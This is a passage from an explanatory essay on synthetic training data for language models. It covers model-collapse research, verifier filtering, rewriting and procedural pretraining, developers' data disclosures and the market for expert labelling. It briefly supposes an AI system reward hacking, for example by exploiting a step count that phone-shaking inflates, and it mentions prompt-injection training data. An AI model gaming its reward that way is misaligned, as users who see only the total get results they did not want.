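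Two details of the method make it hard to generalise from these results. In every generation, the models continued blocks of the original articles, so human text still influenced what they wrote even when the training sets contained none, which should have slowed the collapse. But the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random. Beam search drops rare continuations however large the sample is, which should have sped up the collapse.

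### Keeping the old data

In the normal-distribution example, each generation's data replaces the data before it, whereas new text on the web is added to what is already there. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by pretraining small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. This table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

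| Training data | GPT-2, 9 million parameters | Llama 2, 126 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1: original stories | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| Generation 4: original stories and all later ones | 1.74 | 1.59 |
| Generation 4: only the previous model's stories | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Generation 4: as above, but with as much text as in the accumulated set | 2.18 | not tested |

The smaller model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation when each new dataset replaced the last. The final row shows that the extra text was not the only reason accumulation worked.

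Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let c be the expected error of the first fit. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is c · n. If the data accumulate, it is

c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c · π²/6 ≈ 1.64c.

When data accumulates, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds c/i² to the squared error, where c is the amount the first generation adds. After ten generations, the error is 1.55c with accumulation and 10c if each dataset replaces the last. If each replacement dataset is also larger than the one before, the error is 2.93c and keeps growing slowly. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the π²/6 limit for accumulation to other statistical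 models.

By this formula, the accumulated synthetic data still do some harm, because the error would be lowest after the first generation. The language models improved instead, probably because a larger dataset also meant more training steps, and they had not learned everything from one pass through the original stories. For models trained on images of faces, the loss rose slowly under accumulation, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories, so the experiment shows that a training loop can stay close to its original data, but not that it preserves the variety of human writing.

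Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict the reassuring result. They argue that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. (*Context Collapse* (2026) quotes 0.1% for the same finding.) Their theory also concerns regression, and a case with one unknown number shows the idea. Suppose real measurements average 10, synthetic ones average 12, and 1% of the data are synthetic. The overall average approaches 10.02 as the dataset grows, and no amount of additional data in the same proportions will bring it closer to 10. In general, if p is the synthetic share and δ the mismatch between the two sources, the squared error that remains is about

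p² · δ².

Here it is 0.0001 × 4 = 0.0004. If individual measurements have a standard deviation of 2, sampling error is larger than this until the dataset has about 10,000 measurements. A small synthetic share therefore hardly matters in a small dataset, but in a large one it means that adding data eventually stops helping. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models can suffer more from a poor synthetic source, though this may reverse in models large enough to fit their training data exactly.

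Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, and they show that keeping the old data prevents it. Dohmatob and colleagues use the word to mean that more data stop helping, which happens in their model whenever the synthetic share and its mismatch with real data stay constant. Both results can hold for the same training set. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the mismatch, which neither theory can determine. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that purely synthetic training always leads to collapse and that a mixture is safe only if the synthetic part is limited. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later work argues that the more severe predictions rest on strong assumptions and may not hold in realistic training.

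### Filtering by a verifier

Developers usually have a verifier discard some of a model's output before they train on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines where repeated training on synthetic data leads when an imperfect verifier filters the data in every round.

Their analysis again uses regression. With one unknown number, the verifier accepts a value y if

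|y − c| ≤ r + s,

where c is the centre of the range that the verifier considers plausible, r is the distance it allows between c and the truth, and s is an allowance for noise. The verifier never reveals c. It only accepts or rejects each value.

Suppose the true value is 10, but the verifier's centre is 11, with r = s = 1, so it accepts values from 9 to 13. A first model, fitted to a few unlucky measurements, estimates the value as 7. It generates many values around 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and the verifier discards those outside its range. The accepted values average 10.02, which becomes the second model's estimate, so one round removes almost all the error. But if the standard deviation stays at 2, the next three estimates are about 10.7, 10.9 and 11.0, moving past the true value and settling at the verifier's centre.

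Yi and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The loop converges on the truth only if the verifier's centre is exactly right, and otherwise it ends with the verifier's error. A stricter verifier changes how fast the loop converges but not where. A loop that starts on the far side of the verifier's centre, say at 14, improves until its estimate reaches 11 and then stops improving, without passing the truth. The two cases look alike from inside the loop because the share of accepted values rises in both.

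In the short run, filtering helps because it replaces random error with the verifier's bias. A model fitted to a small sample has a large random error, and a verifier with a small bias can remove most of it. Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its digits ended up about as sharp as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. They report that an experiment in which a small language model wrote summaries also agreed with the theory.

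The generator had seen only 500 images, so any further information about digits had to come from the verifier's decisions. If people trained the verifier or do the verifying themselves, their knowledge enters the loop at up to one bit per decision. If the verifier is another language model, the loop drifts towards what that model accepts as correct, including its errors. A proof checker is close to ideal, but even perfect verdicts don't guarantee variety, because the loop could fill up with valid proofs of easy theorems.

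### Rewriting at the scale of pretraining

Most experiments on collapse use small models and many generations. In practice, developers usually train a large model on a single generation of synthetic text, mixed with human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* tested this approach. Its human text was English web text that had not been filtered for quality. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, produced three kinds of synthetic text from web documents: polished rewrites, questions with answers, and textbook-style chapters. The researchers trained models of several sizes on data that was 33%, 67% or 100% one kind of synthetic text, and compared them with models trained only on web text.

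Models learned faster from a mixture of rewrites and web text than from web text alone, but textbook-style material often made them worse. This may be because a rewrite takes most of its content from the original web page, while a textbook chapter uses the page only as a starting point. More of the chapter's content therefore has to come from a seven-billion-parameter model, whose knowledge is narrower than the web's. If so, synthetic text works better when more of its content comes from its source.

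These results don't show how rewriting compares with careful filtering. Part of the advantage may come from cleaning up messy pages, and a developer could also get that benefit by discarding the worst ones. The rewriting model had also learned from its own set of human text, so some of the gain may be distillation. A single round of rewriting can't show whether rewrites of rewrites would still be useful.

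*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) looks for the best recipe for synthetic pretraining data by changing one ingredient at a time: the prompt, the model that does the rewriting, the source pages and the ordinary text in the mixture. The researchers used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, about 3% as many as the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base. They chose the recipe by training models on each candidate dataset and testing their factual knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning. Benchmarks made by people therefore helped determine what the synthetic text looks like, even though nobody read most of it.

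*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* considers a future in which computing power is plentiful but new human text is scarce. The researchers use a fixed set of documents and a model of 300 million parameters, and measure how the best achievable loss changes as they add more rewrites per document. The originals stay in the mixture, both in a separate stream and among the rewrites, so the procedure is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Each rewrite is one step away from a real document, so errors can't build up over generations. However, the rewrites can't add information about events that happened after the original was written.

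### Pretraining on data without an author

A short program can generate training text for as long as it runs, without using a language model. Researchers have trained language models on this kind of text, called procedural data, since at least 2021, usually as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining.

Formal languages are one source. An example is a language of nested brackets, in which "( [ ] )" is correct and "( [ ) ]" is not. To predict the next closing bracket, a network has to remember which brackets are still open and in what order. A reader needs a similar skill to connect "are" with "keys", eight words earlier, in the sentence "The keys that the man by the door lost are mine". The skill may therefore carry over from brackets to natural language, even though the brackets have no meaning.

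*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares four kinds of data for this first stage: artificial grammars, cellular automata, music and protein sequences. Each rule in the grammars has a probability, so that, for instance, a noun phrase is an article and a noun 60% of the time. With cellular automata, the model sees several runs of the same rule from different starting rows and has to work out the rule to predict the next cells.

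Some of these sources contain more human influence than others. The researchers derived their grammar rules from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists had annotated for grammatical structure, so the artificial sentences contain a summary of human labels. Music is also a human product, although it doesn't describe the world as sentences do. Evolution produced the protein sequences and people only recorded them, so the sequences contain information about nature that doesn't come from human knowledge.

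*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses automata in which a small neural network, instead of a table, determines each cell's next state. Different networks give different rules, so the supply of rules is practically unlimited. The researchers selected automata within a chosen range of complexity, which makes sense because Finzi and colleagues found that some rules produce only trivial patterns or noise. They first trained a language model to predict how the automata develop, then pretrained it on human text as usual.

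As a first stage, the automata worked better than either ordinary web text or the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, which is surprising because the second stage was about language. Possibly, web text in the first stage mostly teaches what the second stage would have taught anyway, whereas with automata the network has to infer a hidden rule from the data in front of it, which web text seldom requires. The comparison concerns only the first stage, so it doesn't show that automata can replace the web pages in the second.

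*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) likewise treats procedural data as a complement to ordinary data. It reports benefits for natural language, code and informal mathematics, and these persisted after fine-tuning for particular tasks. Keeping only certain layers of the warmed-up network and starting the rest afresh sometimes worked better. This suggests the warm-up teaches some reusable operations along with habits that suit only the artificial data.

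In all these designs, the large human dataset comes afterwards. The developers of the neural automata hope eventually to do all pretraining on synthetic data and then use a small, carefully chosen set of human texts to teach meaning. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a capable model. Cowsik and colleagues trained models on the output of generated programs alone, but those models were very small. A model trained this way can learn to detect repetition and apply this skill to a web page, but it cannot learn that "dog" refers to an animal, because nothing about the programs depends on what English speakers mean by the word.

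### Stretching human records or adding to them

Self-Instruct, rewriting and generating questions from documents all make more training text from human records. This can help a lot, because a model rarely learns everything on a page from reading it once, and it can learn more from a new phrasing or a question. The new text can even state conclusions that nobody had written down, as long as they follow from the documents. When the rewriting model is stronger than the one in training, the text also passes on some of the stronger model's knowledge, which is new to the student but mostly came from other human records.

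Procedural data give a model practice in working out the consequences of rules, which doesn't depend on those records. A verifier adds whatever it can detect that the generator could not, which may be the result of running a program or just another model's opinion. To learn facts about the world that no one has written down, a training loop needs observations, such as protein sequences or laboratory measurements.

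To get more training out of human records, a developer first has to know which records are human. Shumailov and colleagues note that models now write some of the text on the web, and that it is unclear how to track this text at scale. They expect developers who collected their data before language models became common to have an advantage, and they recommend preserving access to the original sources.

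## What developers still obtain from people

Commercial developers combine many of the methods described so far and add whatever human material they can get. They disclose some of this in technical reports and system cards, which describe a model's training and safety tests at release. Companies that let anyone download a model's weights usually disclose more than companies that only sell access.

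### What the developers disclose

The Qwen team at Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models, from which R-Zero starts, on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), earlier Qwen models wrote some of this text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Reinforcement learning for reasoning came later and used only 3,995 problems, all of which a verifier could check. It raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps. Before that stage, a model wrote worked solutions for fine-tuning, and human annotators assessed its answers where it kept failing. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences supplied part of the reward.

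Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gave models a larger role in *Kimi K2* (2025). To teach tool use, it collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had models invent more than 20,000 others. Models then wrote the tasks and scoring rubrics, played the users and judged the attempts. For software engineering, Moonshot relied on problems people had reported on GitHub, with tests a computer could run. Where no such check existed, the model compared its own replies using written rubrics, some of which human annotators had written.

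Developers of closed models describe their data sources in a sentence or two. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's list for GPT-5 (August 2025) covers public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. Neither company gives amounts.

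| Input | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | Claude 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens | 15.5 trillion tokens | Amount not disclosed | Amount not disclosed |
| Demonstrations | A few thousand conversational examples, then a larger set mostly from models | Mostly from models, with human checks | From models and annotators, amount not disclosed | From contractors, amount not disclosed | From human trainers, amount not disclosed |
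| Preference labels | 66,000 pairs that a model compared | From people, number not disclosed | Mostly the model's own judgements | From crowdworkers, number not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tasks and environments | Competition problems, answers and program tests | 3,995 problems for reasoning, others not itemised | Real and invented tools, GitHub problems | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Written principles | Safety guidelines | Not disclosed | Rubrics | A constitution | A published Model Spec |

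Training for all five models began with human text. In the open reports, models now write many of the demonstrations and do some of the judging, but people still supply most of the problems that have trustworthy answers. Readers cannot tell from the closed developers' system cards whether those companies buy a few thousand expert tasks or several million.

### The market for expert work

Developers' purchases give a rough idea of what they can't yet produce themselves. Vendors used to sell mainly labels. They now also sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint for a model to practise making slides in, then hires management consultants or designers to write a rubric for a good slide deck or to grade samples.

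Coding environments depend more on records of past work. Vendors buy companies' code, including the bugs and the repairs, and a developer gives the model a version from before a repair to see whether it finds the fix. Unlike the consultants, who wrote their rubric for training, the engineers fixed the bug as part of their ordinary work, and their fix was used to check a model's answer years later.

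The data company Scale AI says that reinforcement learning makes up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). A training environment for banking websites has to allow for almost every step a customer might take. Scale's figure describes its own business, and the company benefits if developers believe that everyone else is buying environments.

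Nobody has published a total for what developers pay people. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on external data at billions of dollars a year but doesn't break it down by company or type of data.

More is known about Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and researchers to write tasks and judge answers. In November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as PYMNTS reports in *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Its revenue figures are less certain because they come from a financial document that The Information reported on and that 茄子 summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). According to that summary, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, roughly $560 million, came from companies that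 develop foundation models (large general-purpose models). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

One of the revenue figures in this account looks wrong. Half-year revenue is given as 70% higher than in the first half of 2025, and also higher than in all of 2025. Together these imply revenue of about $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second, which is an unlikely drop for a company growing so fast.

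The estimates for China come from news reports rather than company accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes found that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That total covers all kinds of labels, with no separate figure for environments. ChinaTalk, relying partly on an unnamed source at a Chinese laboratory, identified at least nine American companies that sell data to such laboratories. It also reports that American laboratories may pay four or five times the usual price for exclusive use of an environment, so some of the spending buys exclusivity rather than extra human work.

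These sums are small beside the cost of compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 16 times what Mercor received from all its foundation-model customers in the same months. That ratio overstates the gap a little, because Anthropic's spending includes running Claude for customers and other vendors also sell expert work. Some compute, around 20% by guesses that Transformer cites, also goes into making data.

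Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models grow more capable, a claim in which he has a commercial interest. Rising sales are consistent with it, but sales would also rise if developers were buying a lot of expertise once, before models could replace it. ChinaTalk notes that environments lose value as models improve, and that after a while a developer might as well have a model such as GPT-6 Astra make the slides, or even the environment. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, though its contractors' pay is presumably separate and much larger.

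### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply of pretraining text comes from the research institute Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to be as large as this stock between 2026 and 2032.

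"Effective" means that the estimate is lowered because much of the web is too poor to train on, and raised because a model can usefully be trained on good text several times. The estimate leaves out private text such as emails and messages, and the dates are based on the assumption that training sets will keep growing much as they have in the past.

The interval is wide, but training sets grow exponentially, so it spans only a few years. If developers started from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens and doubled their data every year, they would reach 100 trillion tokens after about a year and a half, 300 trillion after three years and 1,000 trillion after just under five. Qwen3's total includes text written by models, so this starting point overstates the amount of human text. Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress, because developers could still rewrite the same pages, buy private data or spend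 more on reinforcement learning, all of which they already do.

### Whether scarce data will slow automated research

Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will slow AI systems down in building their successors. Some researchers expect each generation to build a better one within months once AI systems can do AI research. But that research requires many skills besides writing code, including designing experiments, running huge clusters of computers and manufacturing the chips. Much of that knowledge exists only in the heads of the people who do the work, and some depends on studies nobody has run, so even a system that learns more from each example would still need data on these skills.

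Somebody could collect recordings of people at work, but Reed expects this to be slow. Suppose every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI system's questions. He thinks it would take months of recordings to begin, the first attempt to use them would fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to train on this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

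Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading developers, reports a similar limit. Training a model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, requires tasks written by people who are very good at such attacks, and few people are. Companies that rush, he says, "just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial reason to make expertise sound scarce, although the shortage he describes also limits how much he can sell.

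Simulations also can't yet replace data from messy workplaces, because models need that data to simulate them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which also improve through repeated practice but have taken decades to develop because safety limits how quickly each round of practice can happen on real roads.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought replies that much faster learning must be possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Automated researchers could look for an algorithm that learns this quickly in software, where experiments take few resources and answers are easy to check. If the algorithm worked across many digital tasks, a small sample of human work might be enough to confirm that it also worked elsewhere. He also expects someone to remove the bottleneck because they could earn a great deal of money by doing so.

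The teenager example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teenager had already spent some 17 years seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do before those 20 hours, on top of whatever evolution contributed. It shows that a learner with the right preparation needs little practice, but not how much data that preparation takes. Scale's experience is also discouraging. Chetan Rane, who heads its work on environments, told Kantrowitz that models generalise somewhat beyond the training tasks, but that this generalisation has "fundamental limitations".

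The evidence that models can build environments is better. Kimi K2's developers had models invent most of its tools, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner wrote its own programming tasks. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* describes a more recent attempt by the company Induction Labs. A model explored a computer terminal by itself and reached up to five times as many different situations as one that followed a fixed strategy. The company then used only this experience in one stage of training a model to predict what a terminal will do, and says the resulting model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of that skill. The article is promotional and the figures are the company's own. A terminal is also a convenient place to explore, because it responds to every command, right or wrong, and a model's prediction can be checked against that response.

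An environment for making slides has no such answer key. A model may be able to copy PowerPoint and write a thousand requests for slide decks, but if it also writes the rubric, the rubric contains only what the model already associates with good slides. The consultants' rubric may contain something the model lacks. In an essay on what might follow human-level AI, Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind expects self-improvement to work partly through data that systems generate, and gives AlphaZero as an example, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026). He adds that such processes can stall when evaluation methods aren't reliable enough, according to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*.

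Only some AI research can be checked automatically. A computer can measure, without any expert, whether a new training method lowers a model's prediction error or whether a program runs faster. In these areas Davidson's reply looks strong, and the automated alignment researchers that Anthropic tested are an early example, though people had chosen their benchmarks. There is no quick way to check whether a research direction will matter in two years, or whether a plan for running a chip factory is good. Reed's argument seems more convincing for questions like these. If developers began to buy much less expert work while their models kept improving at jobs outside software, that would be good evidence against him, but Mercor's sales so far support his argument.

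### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by acting in the world and learning from the results, and that this experience will eventually far outweigh human data. Agents would learn continuously over months or years, instead of finishing their training before release.

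Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on what happens after an action rather than on someone's opinion of it beforehand. A person can only guess from a recipe whether a cake will be good, but finds out by eating it. Silver and Sutton argue that judging actions in advance limits an agent to what its judges can recognise as good, because an unfamiliar but better plan would get a low score. People can still provide rewards under this scheme by reporting how the cake tasted.

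Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, and that he wants a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026), the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. In June it arranged to use Google Cloud's chips to build what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). The company has disclosed only information about its money, staff and chips, so the case for its approach still rests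 on earlier results, mostly from games.

Somebody also has to decide what such a system should learn to achieve. Kahn notes that the person training the model sets the reward, in the real world as in games. A pedometer can count a person's daily steps, but someone has to decide whether walking more is the goal. Silver and Sutton propose that a user state an aim, such as getting fitter, and that a neural network combine measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust how it combines them when the user is dissatisfied. The user would then contribute only the aim and complaints about the results. This would leave room for reward hacking, because shaking a phone can raise a step count, and a user who sees only the total would have no reason to complain.

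Where a system practises also matters. A simulator is fast and safe, but people or models have to write it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two men, who have founded a company called Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their big world hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation needs constant updating. For example, a simulated shop contains only the kinds of customer its authors thought of, so an agent could practise there indefinitely without learning about a fashion that started last week.

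This objection is weak for Go, where the rules fully define the game, and for formal mathematics, but much stronger for shops, hospitals and roads. It also applies less to the world models in Silver and Sutton's plan, which are internal simulations that an agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions. If the agent keeps correcting its world model against what actually happens, the model can keep up with changes in the world, whereas a hand-written simulator stays the same until someone rewrites it.

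The main argument for building on language models is that it avoids the cold-start problem. A network with random weights would fail every time at running a shop, whereas a pretrained model already encodes what a shop is and succeeds at some tasks on its first attempts. Training on experience can then add to the human knowledge in the model, as it did in AlphaProof.

Time is the other difficulty. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days during its first training run. If each game had been an hour-long laboratory test, one laboratory running continuously would have needed 559 years, and a thousand laboratories about 204 days. Some experiments can't be shortened, and a trial of a drug that slows ageing might take 60 years. Starting from human records would spare an agent many of these experiments, but it would also start the agent with human ideas about what is worth trying.
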